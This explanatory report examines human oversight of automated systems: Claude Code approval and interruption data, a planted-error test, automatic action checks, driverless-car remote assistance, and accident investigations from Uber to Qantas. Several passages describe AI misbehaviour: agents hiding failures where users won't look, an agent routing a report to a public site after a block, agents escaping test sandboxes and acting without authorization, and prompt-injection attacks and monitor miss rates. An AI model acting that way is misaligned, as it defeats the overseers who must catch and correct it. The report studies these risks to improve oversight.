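The first three rows of the table come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The other rows come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving the user's message and stopping.

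| What users of Claude Code did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission request | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Began with all permission requests switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Let every action run without approval (new users) | about 20% of sessions |
| Let every action run without approval (after 750 sessions) | over 40% of sessions |
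| Interrupted the agent (after about 10 sessions) | 5% of turns |
| Interrupted the agent (more experienced users) | about 9% of turns |

The 97% covers only the commands that users are still asked to approve. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any command that starts Python or a similar language, which is nearly the same. Almost half of users have in effect stopped approving commands if these are shares of all users, or about a quarter if they are shares of the users with rules.

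Experienced users approve less often and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of five common reasons does not include preventing harm, so people seem to interrupt mainly to steer the work.

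The agent also stops by itself to ask questions, which is a form of deferral. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These counts exclude some oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing the agent before it starts, by configuring it and revising its plan.

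### Why a low intervention rate is ambiguous

People reject an action either because they have caught an error or because they have mistaken a right action for a wrong one. In the terms of the break-even model, the share of actions they reject is

ec + (1 − e)f

Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission requests, but that rate alone isn't enough to work out how many wrong commands they approve. The rate would be 3% if 3% of commands were wrong and users rejected all of those and no others. It would also be 3% if 10% of commands were wrong and users rejected a fifth of those, along with about 1.1% of the right ones. They would then approve 80 wrong commands per 1,000 requests.

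Results can help decide between such explanations. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent's improvement probably explains at least part of the fall in interventions. But an agent can succeed at a task and still cause a harmful side effect that nobody notices.

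A planted-error test measures the catch rate directly. For Anthropic's test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured.

Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command they were shown. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, these two rates come from different people, and those who got through many requests may have been less careful from the start.

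The testers also caught little that the check missed, rejecting only six of those 116 commands, or 5%. Asking a person to approve every command that had passed the check would therefore have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Developers protecting their own projects may be more careful than testers with nothing to lose, but they would have to be far more careful to raise the rate substantially.

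### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents damages the abilities oversight requires, and that the way companies design agents makes this worse.

The argument begins with a developer who wants the agent to finish the job and also has to judge whether each step is safe. Judging safety requires keeping track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it is using. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

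Over time, users' skills also fade, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. An agent that can predict which parts of its work its user will not inspect could also confine its failures to those parts.

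Some of these claims are better supported than others. The results of Anthropic's planted-error test are consistent with the claim about fatigue, but they cannot prove that fatigue caused the drop. Most of the evidence that skills fade comes from other uses of AI and automation and from users' own accounts. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it only potential and don't measure it.

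They group their remedies under six headings.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Users record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Behavioral monitoring | Planted errors test the user, and a miss leads to a break or retraining |
| Training and exercises | Users regularly do the underlying task without AI |
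| Workload and scheduling | Several people share long or high-stakes oversight work |
| Role design | The person who approves an output does not benefit from its approval |

Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on agents. Committing to a decision first has a mixed record, and it did not help the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the employer tracks reading time can leave the request open longer.

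Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks for authorization when its plan is already under way. Anthropic's figures suggest that people do adapt, by interrupting agents instead of approving their actions, but do not show whether this catches more errors. Others expect better explanations to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that explanations need attentive readers and that no interface can relieve someone at the end of a long session. They respond to a third objection, that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, by pointing out that alignment training often relies on human ratings, which poor oversight makes less reliable.

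### Replacing most approvals with automatic checks

Many practitioners conclude from approval fatigue that software should do most of the checking. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* presents human approval as a weak security control, citing an earlier approval rate of 93%. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The check reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

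In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check stopped this and asked the user what to do. Simon Willison, an independent developer, agrees that such a check is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

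Anthropic commissioned a test of that risk. With the check on, none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded. But only about 1 in 1,100 attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without the check, so the test could show little benefit from it. A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative about the check itself. The check's miss rate across the attack sets fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response to Apollo's first attacks.

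Evidence from actual use also favors the check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, a model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own settings. The check may also block safe commands. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure does not show how many of the blocks were right.

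Even supporters of automatic checking have people approve some actions. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses automatic checking for all coding but goes back to reviewing each item when the work affects other teams. A 2026 incident report by the UK AI Security Institute describes a human reviewer stopping a harmful change. The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people engage more when they review a few larger decisions, although many of those rejections may reflect the reviewers' taste rather than errors in the plans.

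A reviewer who catches few mistakes can still be worth consulting if those mistakes would do enough damage. Suppose that one in 1,000 proposed deletions is a mistake and a reviewer catches 17% of them. If a mistaken deletion destroys 1,000 hours of work, each review saves about ten minutes on average, which is probably more time than the review takes. If it destroys one hour of work, each review saves about 0.6 seconds. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks and limits on which actions need human approval, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about how much effort companies should put into keeping people skilled and alert.

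### Remote assistance and remote driving

Remote assistants advise a car that stays in control, whereas remote drivers steer it themselves. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, allows only remote assistance. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if a truck gets no answer, it should carry out a safe maneuver by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

The boundary is less clear at other companies. In its reply to Senator Markey, Tesla said that staff can take temporary control only at 2 miles an hour or less, or at up to 10 if the car's software allows them direct access. Waymo has a tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training.

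A remote assistant's advice to a driverless car can matter as much as direct control of it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

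This was in effect a false override, because the car had stopped correctly and the person's answer set it moving. It also shows a limit to the companies' assurance that their cars can reject bad advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject an answer it requested because its own assessment was uncertain.

### Staffing, requests and delays

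By Waymo's figures, about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, when the cars were providing about 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds per ride. If assistants were busy half the time and each request took ten seconds, they could handle about five requests per ride. The staffing figures are therefore consistent with both frequent and very rare requests for help.

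Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen substantially but withholds the rate as a trade secret. It also argues that the rate is not very informative, because the car resolves most questions before anyone answers. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. James Peng, chief executive of the Chinese driverless-car company Pony.ai, told the news outlet 36Kr that staff per vehicle will not rise significantly as the fleet grows, according to KrASIA's *Pony.ai CEO James Peng on the company's path in autonomous driving*.

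Companies have been more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo reports a median of 150 milliseconds one way for its US centers and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, gives 200 milliseconds for Nuro and worst cases of 333 for Zoox and 500 for May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no established limit for remote assistance. Latency matters less for remote assistance because a person needs seconds to read and answer the question.

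Waiting for a free assistant can take much longer than either. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed the answers.

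The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and in one case waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

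An average staffing ratio hides this risk because it does not account for many cars needing help at once. If 70 assistants took 30 seconds over each request, 1,500 simultaneous requests would take about 11 minutes to clear, and a car that got past one dark signal would soon reach another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some stalled cars were blocking others, so assistants who treat each car separately may free them in the wrong order. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that Waymo can now send an instruction to the whole fleet, so that cars at dark signals need not ask assistants for help.

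In 2026, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo for its ratio of remote staff to cars and for how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, but Waymo declined to give either. California's Department of Motor Vehicles introduced training and qualification requirements for remote assistants and drivers (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). NHTSA, the US road safety agency, is updating its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and remote assistance is one of the topics.

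In November, California also barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure. If a car does not detect that it is somewhere it should not be, it sends no request for help, so no remote assistant checks the situation.

### What California's takeover counts measured

For years, companies testing automated cars in California had to report disengagements, which occur when someone or something switches off the automated driving. Many of these were takeovers by the test driver. In 2026 the state dropped the requirement, explaining in California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* that the counts had not provided meaningful safety insights. Miles per disengagement had looked like a simple measure of how well a car drove.

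The main problem was that companies had to report every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so 20 times in 10,000 miles, and one takeover prevents a crash. A second company's drivers wait longer and take over five times in the same distance, preventing three crashes. The second company's cars look four times as good by the official count, although they come close to crashing three times as often. A company that tested on busy streets would also look worse than one that tested on empty roads.

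Counts also depended on what a company treated as a disengagement. A letter from Senator Markey's office contrasts two figures for Waymo. An anonymous former remote operator reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, while the company reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for all of 2020. The letter says the reason for the gap is unclear. The operator may have been counting advice that fell outside the official definition.

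California now asks companies to report a test driver's takeover only when the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. This should remove most precautionary takeovers from the count, although someone at the company still has to decide whether a malfunction was to blame. The state also collects data on hard braking and on driverless cars that become immobilized. Outsiders can verify immobilizations more easily, since bystanders can see a car stuck at a junction.

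### How supervising agents differs from assisting cars

A coding agent that needs approval must request it for every action its rules don't cover, however confident the agent is. This gives people a chance to catch confident errors, but they have to find them among many harmless commands. A driverless car requests help only when it is uncertain, which spares the remote assistant most routine cases but means the car never refers its confident errors to anyone. Automatic checking makes coding agents work more like driverless cars, except that a separate check, as well as the agent's own uncertainty, can bring in the user.

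People supervising AI agents also have more time to answer than those assisting driverless cars. An agent can wait hours for permission, and users feel pressure to answer quickly because they want to get on with the work. A car's surroundings change while the assistant is reading the question, so a correct answer may be out of date when it arrives. The user of a coding agent can also often undo a mistake, but nobody can reverse a collision. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API are irreversible.

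If nobody answers an AI agent's permission request, the command doesn't run, which is nearly always safe. Under automatic checking, an action that passes the check runs without anyone's approval. A driverless car usually stops or pulls over as a fallback, which does little harm when one car does it on a quiet street but can block a city's ambulances when hundreds do it at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that cars generally stop and ask for help when unsure, and called the San Francisco blackout an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software.

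### What operators' own data can show

Operators' figures are good evidence of how people use a single product and how that use changes over time. Anthropic can follow the same users over hundreds of sessions, which no outside researcher could do. The figures are much weaker evidence for comparisons between companies, because each company chooses its own definitions and what to publish. Anthropic, for example, released its comparison of people and software when it was making the software the default.

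Some of the numbers are also estimates. Anthropic reports that 73% of agents' actions through its programming interface appear to have a person involved in some way. Its model Claude classified the actions, and privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. The true share could be higher, since a customer may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

Outcomes are more informative than counts of interventions. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. If the comparison is fair, the cars and their assistants together are much safer than ordinary drivers. But it is impossible to tell from these figures how many crashes the assistants prevented or caused, and the figures leave out problems other than crashes, such as a car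 blocking an ambulance.

Waymo and Tesla already hold better evidence on their human overseers than they gave in their replies to Senator Markey. Waymo measures the speed and correctness of its assistants' answers, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week, but neither reply included the results. A 2025 outside audit of Waymo's program covered training, procedures and compliance with industry practice. An auditor who checked a random sample of 1,000 answers could estimate an error rate of around 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points, without revealing how often the cars request help.

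## Accident investigations of failed and successful interventions

After a serious accident, investigators can often obtain data that companies otherwise keep private. They use it to reconstruct what the machine did, what the person could see and whether there was still time to act.

### How investigators reconstruct an accident

Accident investigations are themselves human-machine efforts, in which people explain a failure by comparing and interpreting machine records. In March 2018, for example, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian. For the official report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators compared Uber's driving logs with data from the car's built-in Volvo recorders. They also used video from inside and outside the car, phone records, interviews and visits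 to the site.

Some of this evidence contradicted the rest. The driver said that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet had logged no activity at that time, and streaming records showed a television program playing on her account throughout the trip. The dashcam video was also misleading. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who went to the road at the same time of night found it much better lit than it appeared in the video. A police officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, though this was easier than the driver's task because the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for.

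### Uber, Tempe, 2018

Uber's driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 miles an hour | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
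| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around an object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registered an emergency and held back braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

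The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Its software had detected her early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a crash, the car would not brake hard only to reduce the impact.

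An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB calculated that braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The estimate seems cautious because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time available, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would at full speed. Vasquez looked up too late to brake within that time, and the alert came too late for any driver to do so. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert for a different reason, and she had taken control three seconds later. With the same response time, even an alert at the start of the delay would not have helped.

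Before the crash, the driver of the Uber test car had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened. Uber had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber had removed the second employee from each car about five months before the crash.

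Uber also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British research center found similar results with a real car and a dummy.

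The NTSB found that the probable cause was the backup driver, Vasquez, being distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

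Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Vasquez's lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the program played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The streaming records show only what was playing, so they cannot rule this out. In both accounts, her eyes were off the road. What caused the crash is a separate question from whether she was in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she barely controlled.

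### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Pilots who were paying attention lost control of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one sensor gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The reading triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when this angle seemed too high. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it started again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

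In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. If trimming was not enough, they were supposed to cut off the electric trim with two switches. In 2019 the NTSB pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots did not face the accompanying alarms. US House investigators later reported that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond and had called the outcome catastrophic.

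On the Lion Air flight, the captain's control column began shaking at takeoff to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the plane dived into the sea about 11 minutes after takeoff.

Boeing had reminded pilots of the cutoff switches before the second crash. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The procedure worked only if pilots applied it before the plane was too far out of trim or flying too fast. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, but the NTSB objected that they had paid too little attention to how the crew had flown the plane.

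In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to deceive the US aviation regulator about MCAS. A jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of related fraud charges in 2022. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaching the 2021 agreement. The two sides reached a new agreement, and a judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025.

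### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost over $460 million because of a fault that its staff could see but not identify. The account in SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US markets regulator, runs as follows:

1. In the last days of July 2012, a technician installed new trading software on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
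2. At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems began sending staff emails about an error. They had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them.
3. When trading began, orders reaching the eighth server activated old code that could no longer tell when an order had been filled. It kept buying and selling.
4. Senior staff saw huge holdings building up in one account. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these came from.
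5. Technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This activated the old code on those servers too.
6. After about 45 minutes, Knight stopped the orders. It had made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

The eventual loss works out to about $10 million for each of those 45 minutes. A misdiagnosis caused the fifth step, a false override. Technicians did not need a diagnosis to stop the orders, but Knight had no procedure for when they should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

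The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and did not show the limits on each account. The account in question had a $2 million limit that was not linked to anything that could block new orders, and its holdings reached more than 3,000 times that amount.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. It had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing that fault without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

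### Cruise, San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and began moving the car out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

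No one was in the car to intervene, and it moved off before remote staff could assess what had happened. Engineers hired by Cruise concluded that a human driver would have known about the impact and checked before driving on. The safe action here was to stay still until someone had looked under the car, although pulling over is normally a sensible fallback.

Cruise's explanation to regulators also failed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had first shown it video only up to the initial stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video in several meetings with officials. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and the employees, who knew about the dragging, did not mention it. The recorded data included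 the second movement, but people still had to point it out to the officials.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety agency $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

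### Qantas Flight 72, 2008

The flight computers of an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pushed its nose down in response to false angle-of-attack readings, but the crew landed it safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), attributes the accident to two coinciding faults. First, one of the three units that measured the plane's speed, altitude and angle of attack began sending brief false values. Second, the flight computers could miss repeated false values that came 1.2 seconds apart. They compared the three units and responded to a false value by using a stored one for 1.2 seconds.

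The autopilot disconnected at 12:40 p.m. local time, and the captain took manual control. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded, although the plane was not close to either condition. The captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, but those on the first officer's screen and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by them. Two minutes later the nose dropped sharply, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the control stick at once, but the plane did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before climbing back to its original altitude.

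Sixteen seconds after the nose dropped, the second officer told everyone over the loudspeaker to sit down and fasten their seat belts. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later. As an intervention, the announcement addressed the effects of the computers' error rather than the error itself, and it may have prevented injuries.

None of the pilots knew what was wrong. New fault messages kept displacing old ones, and the crew were distracted by warning sounds they could not silence. Switching off one flight computer, as maintenance staff suggested by satellite phone, did not stop the warnings. The crew decided to land at the nearest suitable airport in case the nose dropped again. The captain flew by hand while the other pilots dealt with the faults, and they landed 50 minutes after the first drop. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

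The Qantas pilots had several advantages over the Lion Air crew. They had instruments they could trust, and they were at 37,000 feet instead of about 5,000. The false command to lower the nose lasted less than two seconds, and the controls then worked almost normally, whereas MCAS kept repeating its command on the Lion Air flight. The Qantas pilots also did not have to find the cause to fly the plane.

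The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate, but thought it very unlikely that the design flaw could have led to anything worse. The false command ended without the captain's help. The case is therefore good evidence that people can manage after an automated system fails, but it does little to show that these pilots prevented a crash. According to the ATSB, Airbus later gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit and redesigned the software. After three years, investigators still had not found what triggered the false values.

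### Incidents with AI agents

Researchers have begun to analyze incidents with AI agents in a similar way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) discusses security tests in which agents escaped their test environment and affected real systems, with some of the usual safeguards reduced or switched off. It traces such an incident through four levels: the agent finds a way out, it continues past the point where it should have stopped, it acts on real systems without authorization, and the incident exposes weak oversight by the people running the test. Investigators who stopped at the first level would recommend closing one gap and leave the weak oversight uncorrected.

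Pan and colleagues rely partly on accounts from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have a stake in how people interpret the incidents. The Cruise case shows why independent access to the data matters. The NTSB's unfinished investigation of the Waymo school-bus incident could provide an independent account of a remote assistant's mistake.

### Recurring causes

Warnings helped only when people could tell how to respond. Vasquez got no usable warning, while the Lion Air pilots got several warnings at once, none of which named MCAS. Knight's 97 emails went to people who did not normally read that kind of message. The Qantas crew also got many misleading warnings, but they could check them against a reliable source. Adding alarms is therefore less useful than giving the overseer an independent way to check the machine.

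More time helps only if people can use it. Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the market's opening, and the Lion Air pilots had several minutes in which the cutoff switches could have saved them, but both first had to understand an unfamiliar failure. People can use a short time much better if they have a simple action that is safe whatever the cause, such as disconnecting from the market.

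Uber and Boeing both relied on a human response that they had not tested under realistic conditions. Uber trained its drivers with dummies that stepped into the road, but this training could not show how the drivers would behave after dozens of uneventful laps. Boeing tested pilots without the full set of alarms.

Designers can look for such assumptions before building anything. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose examining each point where a machine passes information to a person. Their example is a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. They based it on a 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land a plane sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

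If the AI's advice takes too long to understand, controllers may start to ignore it or may follow it without understanding it. The method can identify both risks, but only a trial with busy controllers would show how often each occurs, and Larwood and colleagues did not run one.

The safe way to intervene depends on the situation. Knight Capital could have disconnected its trading system, and the Cruise car should have stayed where it was. A plane in flight cannot stop, so its crew needs a simpler mode of control that still works when the automation fails. The Qantas pilots had one, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew's backup, the manual trim wheel, was too hard to turn at high speed.

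### Hindsight and missing successes

People who know how an accident ended tend to overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it, a tendency called hindsight bias. Knowing the outcome can also make the same decision look worse. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anesthesiologists reviewing medical cases were about 30 percentage points less likely to judge the same care appropriate when they read that the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary.

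Knight Capital's emails are an example of how hindsight can distort an inquiry. After the losses, 97 messages about an error look like an obvious warning. To judge them fairly, investigators need to know how many similar messages staff received on ordinary days and how many of those mattered. Investigators can reduce the bias by working forward through the events, using only what people knew at each moment. They can also put other pilots or drivers in a simulator without telling them what will go wrong. If most of them make the same mistake, replacing the original pilot or driver will not solve the problem.

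Accident files also contain too few successful interventions, because an error that someone corrects in time seldom leads to an investigation. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same plane with the same fault, used the cutoff switches and reached their destination. Investigators reconstructed that flight only because the plane later crashed. The earlier crew's entry in the maintenance log left out both the stall warning and the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

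Careless oversight that happens to do no harm is also missing from accident files. Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap and nothing happened. Without the later crash, probably nobody would have watched the video.

This selection makes it impossible to calculate a catch rate from accidents alone. Suppose one system has 1,000 dangerous failures and its overseers catch 95% of them, while another has 100 and its overseers catch half. Both systems produce 50 accidents, so their accident files show the same number of missed failures. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports to classify causes, not to estimate how often failures occur. Estimating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or tasks completed.

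The ATSB found that the Qantas accident was the only known case of the design flaw affecting a plane's flight path in more than 28 million flight hours. It also found two other flights on which a unit had produced the same kind of false data without making the plane dive. One of these, in 2006, involved the same unit on the same plane, two years before the accident.

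## Law and responsibility when human and machine fail together

Accident investigators establish how a failure happened, and courts and regulators decide who is legally responsible. If an overseer missed a machine's error, the fault may lie with the overseer, with an employer who allowed too little time for checking, or with the company that built the machine. The main European rules require organizations to enable a person to intervene, but they do not set a standard for how many errors that person must catch.

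### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the deployer to take. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

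- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

This list covers causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It touches on the third, self-control, only by mentioning automation bias, and it leaves out the fourth, the overseer's intentions. It requires that people can stay aware of this bias but doesn't require them to resist it. Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

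*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough. Without such definitions, an inspector can check that a stop button exists but not whether anyone would press it in time.

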